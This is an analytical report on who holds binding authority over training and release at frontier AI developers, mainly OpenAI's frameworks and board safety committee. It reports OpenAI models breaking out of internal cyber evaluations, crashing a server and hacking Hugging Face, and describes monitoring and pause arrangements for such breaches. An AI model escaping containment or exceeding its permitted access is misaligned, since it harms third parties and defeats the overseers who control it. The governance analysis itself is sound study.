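# Binding decision rights for safety staff over training and release at AI developers

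## What it means to hold a decision right over a model

A decision right over a model is a recognised power to decide whether a specified action, such as a training run or a public release, goes ahead. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a safety function that assesses and limits the risks of those models. It includes researchers who test for dangerous abilities, officers who report the findings and committees that review them. Some safety staff hold decision rights, while others have only an advisory role, meaning a right to be heard before someone else decides.

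Whether a safety team holds a decision right over a model becomes clear when company leaders disagree with the team. Suppose the team reports after testing that a new model is not ready, but the chief executive thinks the team is being too cautious and wants to release it. Some companies would release the model on schedule and file the report. Others would have to delay the launch until more safeguards were in place or a group of directors had heard both sides.

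Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some fear that executives will put profit first. These anonymous accounts explain why staff might want a blocking right, but they don't describe an executive overriding a safety team, so we can't tell from them whether staff lack that right.

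### Where in a model's life someone can say no

A model passes through several stages, and a power to block one of them need not reach the others.

Training comes first and can occupy a large computing cluster for months. Someone can refuse to start the run or pause it partway. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Some insiders at the two companies want to stop training new models altogether. Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Blocking a model at this stage usually means refusing to accept that the tests are finished.

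The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without any public release. This stage is easy to overlook because there is no launch to cancel, but Mills says unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company may then offer a limited release to chosen customers, and finally a general release to anyone who wants access. A company can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

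Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, a veto over public release would block very little.

Developers attach some of these checkpoints to a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. A model triggers the checkpoint when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that brings extra duties. A framework might provide that once a model can give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must add certain protections before release. This narrows the debate from whether the model feels ready to whether it has crossed the threshold and whether the protections work.

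Someone still has to settle that narrower argument. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designate makes the decision. A framework can therefore set demanding thresholds and still leave safety staff as advisers.

### The ladder of rights

Safety staff can have several levels of authority between knowing about a launch and being able to stop it. These are easiest to tell apart by asking what a determined chief executive would have to do to release the model anyway.

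| Right | What the holder can do | What the chief executive must do to ship anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | See the plans and the test results | Share them |
| Advising | Give a view before the decision | Listen |
| Delaying | Hold the launch for a set time or until a stated condition holds | Wait, or satisfy the condition |
| Vetoing subject to appeal | Block the launch unless a named person or body lifts the block | Win the appeal |
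| Vetoing finally | Block the launch with no appeal inside the company | Change the holder's mind |

Ordinary management practice has much the same steps. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* describes a scheme for assigning decision roles in which some people give input, some must agree, and one person decides ("has the D"). In a Forbes column, three of the firm's consultants explain that people who give input may comment on a recommendation but not veto it, while those who must agree have to sign off before it moves forward.

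Bain & Company says that anyone who refuses that sign-off must either offer an alternative or take the issue to the person who decides. If that person is a chief executive who wants to release the model, the safety team gets another meeting, but the chief executive can still go ahead. A refusal is a veto only if the person it blocks cannot overrule it, so the appeal has to go to someone else. Under German labour law, for example, a conciliation committee can impose a binding settlement on an employer and its works council, the elected body that represents employees, when the two cannot agree on certain matters.

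Delay rights are harder to rank than they appear in the table. A fixed thirty-day hold could make a company lose its lead over a competitor, and management might make large concessions to avoid it. A hold "until testing is complete" gives safety staff almost no power if the head of product decides when testing is complete.

### Why the proposer should not also approve

The standard argument for having someone other than the proposer approve a decision comes from *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983). The paper divides a decision into four steps: proposing an action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved (monitoring). It groups initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, as decision management, and ratification and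 monitoring as decision control.

They claim that organisations separate management from control whenever the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. A manager who gains from a project and loses little if it fails will tend to propose too many projects, and if the same manager also approves them, there is no check. Auditors apply the same rule on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

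Fama and Jensen make an exception that matters for companies run by their founders. They think that when a few people hold all the relevant knowledge in a small firm, it is efficient for those people to both manage and control decisions, provided that they also own the firm. Ownership acts as a check because the owners bear the losses from their own mistakes.

A founder with a large stake in an AI developer could claim this exception only for losses that fall on the company. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack on a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares, not on the founder. On this reasoning, the case for separate approval is stronger for dangerous models than for ordinary investments. This goes beyond the original theory, because Fama and Jensen set out to explain which organisations survive in competition and were concerned with protecting investors and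 donors. Competition gives a company much less reason to build controls that protect strangers, so such controls are unlikely to appear unprompted.

A board has the highest level of decision control, including the power to hire, fire and set the pay of top managers, but it depends on information from inside the company. Fama and Jensen therefore expect boards to seek information from managers below the top level. They also expect that top managers, especially those on the board, can in effect be fired only with the board's consent, which protects them from reprisals by their colleagues. A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss without the board's consent lacks this protection and is therefore a less reliable source for the board.

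### Who decides in practice

Rules that give the right of approval to a separate person or group do not necessarily give them control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a simple model to explain why. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the formal right.

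The model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. They face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and some of them are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. By putting in effort, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

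- The superior knows the projects, and picks her favourite. This has probability E.
- Only the subordinate knows them. He proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average she gains from what he likes. This has probability (1 − E)e.
- Neither knows, and no project goes ahead. This has probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

At an AI developer, the superior could be a part-time safety committee with full power to block a release, and the subordinate could be the management team that wants to launch. Suppose E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, which are only illustrative values, since nobody has measured them for a real committee. Management in effect decides with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and nothing happens with probability 0.08. The committee decides with probability only 0.2, even though no one has overruled it or broken a rule.

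The same numbers show how little the paper right is worth by itself. Who holds formal authority makes a difference only when both sides know the facts, which has probability Ee, here 0.18. If the two sides would have made the same choice in half of those cases anyway, handing the veto to the committee changes 9 decisions in 100. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 does far more. Management's share falls from 0.72 to 0.36, without a word of the charter changing. (This holds effort fixed. In the full model each side adjusts to the other, and closer supervision makes the subordinate less willing to investigate.)

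A committee might settle for E = 0.2 partly because investigating takes effort and partly because it trusts management. In the model, the value to the superior of learning the facts is (1 − αe)B, where B is her payoff from her own favourite project and α is the fraction of it she expects from the subordinate's favourite. With e = 0.9, that value is 0.19B if α = 0.9 and 0.73B if α = 0.3, so a committee that believes management shares its aims has little reason to check. The model assumes that everyone knows α, but a real committee has to estimate it, possibly from reports that management wrote.

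Management may also prefer to leave the committee uninformed. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from briefing his superior only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his own best payoff that he can expect when she chooses. At e = 0.9, management would want a better-informed committee only if it expected to keep more than nine-tenths of its best payoff. Urgency and overload also leave a superior less informed. She checks a proposal less thoroughly when there is less time to act on it, and Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up approving them.

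Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that an unknown proposal is, on average, better for the superior than doing nothing, so she approves what she doesn't understand. A safety committee reviewing a dangerous AI model may reasonably assume the opposite. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which one of the plausible projects would harm the superior. She can then refuse everything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules that project out, so she keeps some power even though she has investigated nothing herself. For this to work, she must be able to verify the evidence. A committee could therefore accept test results that an outsider can rerun, but not an assurance that the team is comfortable. The launch must also stay blocked when the committee says nothing, because if silence counts as approval, launches will again go ahead without the committee understanding them.

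It also matters when the holder of a decision right can use it. The paper describes an arrangement in which the subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can only stop it later, at a loss. If the superior gains either 2 or 10 from getting the right project, and loses 5 by reversing course, she steps in only when the gain is 10. A committee that can withdraw a model after release but cannot stop the release is in this position, and will leave moderate problems uncorrected.

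This can also help safety staff who have no formal power. A chief executive who broadly shares the safety team's aims but has no time to study the test results will usually follow its advice, which gives the team real authority. But in the Thursday launch, the chief executive has read the report and disagrees with it. Both sides know the facts and want different things, so whoever has formal authority decides.

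### Trustworthy command

Within AI safety, concern about who controls these decisions goes back at least to a 2017 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend. It appeared five years later, with little editing, as Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The discussion under the post quotes MIRI's own 2017 definition of an "operationally adequate" project. Such a project needs

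- strong operational security, and "research closure", meaning that it can keep its findings from spreading
- trustworthy command
- a commitment to the common good
- a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail
- enough resources, and a heavy priority on alignment work (the work of making the AI do what people intend).

It also needs a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety measures. MIRI said in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all of these conditions.

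"Trustworthy command" is a different remedy from a veto. It places demands on the people at the top and, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, is meant to raise α, the overlap between what the people in charge want and what is good for everyone else. If that works, the safety team will rarely need to block anything. Trustworthy command also requires leaders to understand the test results well enough to judge them, since a well-meaning leader who doesn't will approve whatever the staff put forward.

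A veto is meant for cases where the people in charge turn out to be untrustworthy, or trustworthy but wrong. Its importance depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which leaders will hold back a profitable model. Someone confident of choosing such leaders can treat the veto as a backup, but without that confidence, it matters a great deal who can stop a launch.

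## Who signs off on training and release inside each developer

Most large developers publish some account of who receives a safety review and what that person may do with it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI has described its review process in enough detail for an outsider to follow a model through it.

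### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. For each of these abilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

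Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or tests by outsiders. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, the protections against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk is left. After reading it, the SAG recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the protections too weak and recommends others.

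The chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The SAG therefore has an advisory role and no delay right, even when its review is unfinished. This is the opposite of the default that protects an uninformed committee in Aghion and Tirole's model. The rule against filibustering makes sense for urgent fixes, but the framework already has a fast track for emergencies, and the rule applies to ordinary launches too.

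OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. A chief executive who finds the chair too cautious can appoint someone else when the role rotates. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The framework does not require OpenAI to record whether any member disagreed with the chair.

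The SAG itself approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) and has the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It can therefore insist on a review, but it can't decide the outcome.

The rule against releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards would bind the chief executive more tightly if someone else had the final say on what was sufficient. The SAG makes that assessment, but leadership can reject it. The SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to make them. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

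OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews those decisions.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's safety staff had no veto even before the 2025 rewrite of the framework. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) made the chief executive or a designee the default decision-maker, let the board reverse decisions, and did not allow the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to block a decision by delaying it. The rewrite's more important changes were to what reached the board.

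In 2023 a Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board. The SAG's chair had to share each case with the board when passing it to leadership, and the board was supposed to receive the right documents without having to ask. The 2025 decision rules include neither the monthly report nor any such duty to volunteer documents, but they give the SSC "visibility into processes" and let it require reports. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board kept its formal authority to reverse decisions, but E, its chance of knowing the facts for itself, probably fell, so directors may have to look for bad decisions themselves.

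OpenAI loosened some other checks. The 2023 text provided for consulting the board on SAG appointments, independent audits of the test results, and safety drills at least once a year. The 2025 text doesn't mention consulting the board on appointments. It provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available, and gives drills a lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards.

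OpenAI's release rule depends more on judgement than it did in 2023. That year, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below once protections were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Those scores also rested on judgement, but the current test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for an optimistic reading.

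The earlier version covered training more broadly. It called for tests during a run, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI picks a point during development for review if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. But the 2025 version also added the Safeguards Report and explicitly covers significant AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use.

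The Preparedness team no longer has a role in OpenAI's 2025 decision rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's 2026 additions

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, mainly to satisfy new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks.

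OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in some respects than its older Preparedness Framework. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, and it covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the older framework's definition of severe harm. But it gives less detail about decisions. Its top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, yet reaching that tier does not trigger a halt in development. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the framework does not identify who approves it. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on deployment decisions.

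Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the new framework, and doubts the company's commitment to whatever the framework leaves out. That doubt is speculation, but the group is right about the main omissions, which include the halt at Critical and the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

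OpenAI is also due to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the rewrite in August, after the company's models hacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version anticipated an update before any model reached that level, and called for halting development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. The rewrite does not appear among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

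OpenAI has proposed giving its head of safety more power over training than the SAG has over release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

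*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's steps for approving a training run. A colleague writes a dissent report that identifies weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The SSC and auditors can see the case, and the leaders in charge of the run are held accountable for it in their performance reviews.

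This could be the strongest right OpenAI has offered anyone in its safety function, but its place on the ladder is uncertain. Neither 卜's report nor *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions an appeal or whether the chief executive can lift a veto. 凤凰网 also says each reviewer "should" have the right, and both report that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines. If the chief executive can lift the veto, the head of safety can only object formally and perhaps cause some delay.

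The table sets the September guidelines beside the Preparedness Framework, which still governs internal deployment and release.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Must someone record an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning (guidelines) | Training team, with a dissent report from a colleague | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Not stated | Yes, and the training team must respond |
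| Internal deployment of significant new agents | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | SAG's reasoning only |
| Public release of a frontier model | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board, with the SSC able to halt a release | SAG's reasoning only |

### Anthropic's shared decision

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough for deployment. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. If the two chose to go ahead, then before deployment they had to send their decision, the underlying report and any internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the directors. The policy did not require the consent of the board or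 the trust for deployment, but changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

Requiring two people to approve a decision formally gives each of them a veto, but the 2025 policy set out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and one of them was the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who became the responsible scaling officer in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. That seniority may make it easier for him to refuse the chief executive than it would be for a mid-level safety manager. But he also helps to produce the models, so the arrangement falls short of Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control.

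In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause training whenever it could not implement the required safeguards. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

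Chris Painter of METR worried that once fixed thresholds lose their force, danger could build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The loss of those thresholds also weakens the officer's position, even if Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is correct. Under the old rule, an officer who wanted to stop a training run could point to a missing safeguard. Under the narrower commitment, the officer may also have to argue about how far ahead Anthropic is, and the chief executive can claim to know at least as much about that.

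### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of the other four developers give less detail about who decides. Microsoft's is the clearest, since it gives the final deployment decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Meta's leaves approval to a "leadership team" without specifying its members. Both leave the decision to management, as OpenAI does.

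Google DeepMind requires an "appropriate corporate governance function" to find a safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. Under that wording, the function could be an independent council or a meeting of product executives. In September 2025 the company extended this approach to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. xAI's framework provides for staff who "own" particular risks, but it does not specify who approves a training run or a release.

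### When the strongest models stay inside

Most of these rights are strongest at release. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, but the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade the company's oversight. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff may therefore never reach the stage at which its safety function has the most authority.

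The Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company, but its requirements vary by type of risk. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. A model rated High in biology needs protections against misuse only before external deployment. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, such as limits on who can access the model. It is odd that this requirement is the lightest, because a model can speed up AI research inside the developer without being released. The next threshold up, Critical, calls for a halt in development until suitable standards exist.

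The Hugging Face hack shows that a release veto can do little during internal testing. OpenAI's models broke out during internal cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July, AI agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. At each point, the decision was whether to keep testing, and no launch was at stake. The group could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes.

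OpenAI has since given staff a way to stop some internal work. Under arrangements it described in August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, use tools.

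For that half hour the default favours caution, since uncertainty leads to a pause. The power is still narrow because it begins only after an alarm, so it gives nobody a say over whether a risky run should start. OpenAI also did not specify in its announcement who may restart the work. If the head of research can do so alone, a pause might last only a few hours.

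## OpenAI's board safety committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the staff who review a model's risks, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can still stop the release. The SSC did not originally have that power.

The board created the safety committee in May 2024, six months after firing and quickly rehiring Sam Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman also joined. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine original members, counting Altman, therefore worked for the company whose safety practices they would review.

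The committee spent its first 90 days on that review, and one result was that the committee was redesigned. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman and the other employees left the committee, while D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June, stayed on.

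The new committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. But it was to exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release. Management would brief the committee on test results for major releases, and the committee would meet regularly with people from the safety and security teams. Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek this kind of contact with employees below the top level.

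### The California memorandum

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed making the nonprofit a separate charity with no oversight role, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed it to change that plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important improvement on the 2024 proposal. Those rights are still much narrower than the nonprofit's earlier control over the management of the whole business.

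OpenAI set out its promises in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and clauses 8 to 11 cover the SSC.

On safety and security issues, Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to decisions SSC members make on the committee. It protects a director who delays a lucrative product, because shareholders cannot complain that the director neglected their returns. Violations are harder to catch, because a director who wants the revenue can argue that getting useful AI to the public serves the mission.

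Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a right to object, because nothing goes ahead until the holder agrees. But "effective" might mean that the right has to work in practice, or only that the arrangement roughly amounts to an approval right. The clause also ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, which outsiders know little about. The committee's other powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract.

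Under clause 10, the chair of the SSC must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about safety.

Clause 11 lets the SSC require safeguards "up to and including" halting a model's release, even when the model is below the risk thresholds that would block it. This is useful when the tests have missed something or the thresholds don't measure the danger. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds cover only three kinds of risk, but Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by UNB, that the committee handles "the entire spectrum of safety". That includes harm to chatbot users' mental health.

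Delaware obtained matching commitments on the SSC, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On the ladder of rights, this looks like a veto, since nothing in these clauses lets a chief executive overrule a halt. Altman would have to change the committee's mind, convince people that the dispute was not about safety, or get the nonprofit's board to change the committee. The memorandum makes that last option somewhat harder. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. But replacing a stubborn member with a more agreeable one would not break clause 11, although abolishing the power to halt releases plainly would. The memorandum guarantees Kolter the chair only at the time of the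 restructuring.

The memorandum also doesn't specify whether the full nonprofit board can lift a particular halt ordered by the SSC. If it can, Altman, as a member of that board, would have a vote on whether to do so.

### Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she had told the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence",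 which made it a poor place to learn how OpenAI's safety reviews work.

In the transcript of his May 2026 testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests. Neither account names the models or explains what worried the committee.

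Kolter's specific, sworn testimony shows that the SSC has acted. It is weaker evidence that the SSC could prevail if management objected, because he described requests that management granted. Management may have agreed because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for short delays that caused little disruption. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI changed before release.

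The informal delays may reveal more than the formal ones, because if a question from the committee can hold up a launch, the launch was presumably waiting for the committee to finish. Even a committee that knows little can protect itself by withholding approval until it has seen the evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group lacks this protection because the chief executive can decide without it. The SSC therefore seems to have a working right of delay that the company's own safety staff lack.

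### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The SSC can wait for evidence, but it has to know which evidence to ask for. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. In late 2025 the SSC had four members, all part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help these directors oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive of its own.

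Musk's lawyer had made a similar complaint in closing arguments. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and that they mostly worked on grants. Not For Private Gain also dates the first full-time hires to March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

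Taylor has a point about research, since the SSC can judge a safety report without its own laboratory. But it needs someone who has the time to notice that a report has left out an awkward test, and whose promotion doesn't depend on the people who wrote it.

Under clause 13 of the memorandum, the nonprofit can ask the company for staff, research and models, and the company must provide them free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the SSC is short of staff, that board may not have asked for any. The SSC may also have unannounced help, since the agreement governing this support is not public. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, and the public evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Borrowed employees would only partly solve a shortage, because they would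 go back to work for the people they had been checking.

The overlap between the two boards is better documented. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other three members of the SSC also had duties to the company they were overseeing. Clause 8 reduces this conflict on paper, since the mission alone governs safety decisions in either role. In practice, the same people discuss revenue targets in one meeting and must disregard them in the next. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers deliver together.

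Money could influence even a director who serves only the nonprofit. At the restructuring, the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in the company, worth roughly $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this bonus would favour speed and might bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The directors would not receive the gains, but the Foundation spends its money on causes such as curing diseases, so a director could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves the mission. Clause 8 does little to address this financial motive.

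### How far "safety and security" reaches

The SSC's rights apply to "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain could not tell, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the SSC's approval right and the 2024 resolution, and to confirm that the committee would keep its rights after a stock market listing.

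The most important uncertainty is whether the SSC can stop a training run. Clause 9 gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which on a natural reading includes training. Clause 11 is narrower, because the most drastic measure in it is halting a release. The committee could argue that stopping a dangerous training run is a milder safeguard than cancelling a product, and so within its power. The company could reply that if the attorney general had wanted the SSC to be able to stop training, the clause would have included that power.

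### What the committee heard before the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the SSC has the final say on releases but Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's safety practices.

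If the committee knew about the warning signs and let the tests continue, it either misjudged them or lacked the power to stop an internal test. If it learned of the problem only when the company disclosed it publicly, its powers were irrelevant, and staff need a duty to report incidents to it. Clause 10 does not create that duty. It entitles the chair to what the company's board receives, so if management tells that board nothing, the chair is entitled to nothing. The SSC can require reports under the Preparedness Framework, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

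Safety staff can sometimes fill this gap by talking to directors directly. In October three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak up. They also said Balesni had discussed his work on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection with both board members and executives. OpenAI denies that it punished them for speaking out about safety and, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the reason, if their colleagues are now more cautious about approaching directors, the SSC will depend more on what management chooses to tell it.

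A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The SSC could get independent information from these groups without hiring anyone, provided that it hears from them directly.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

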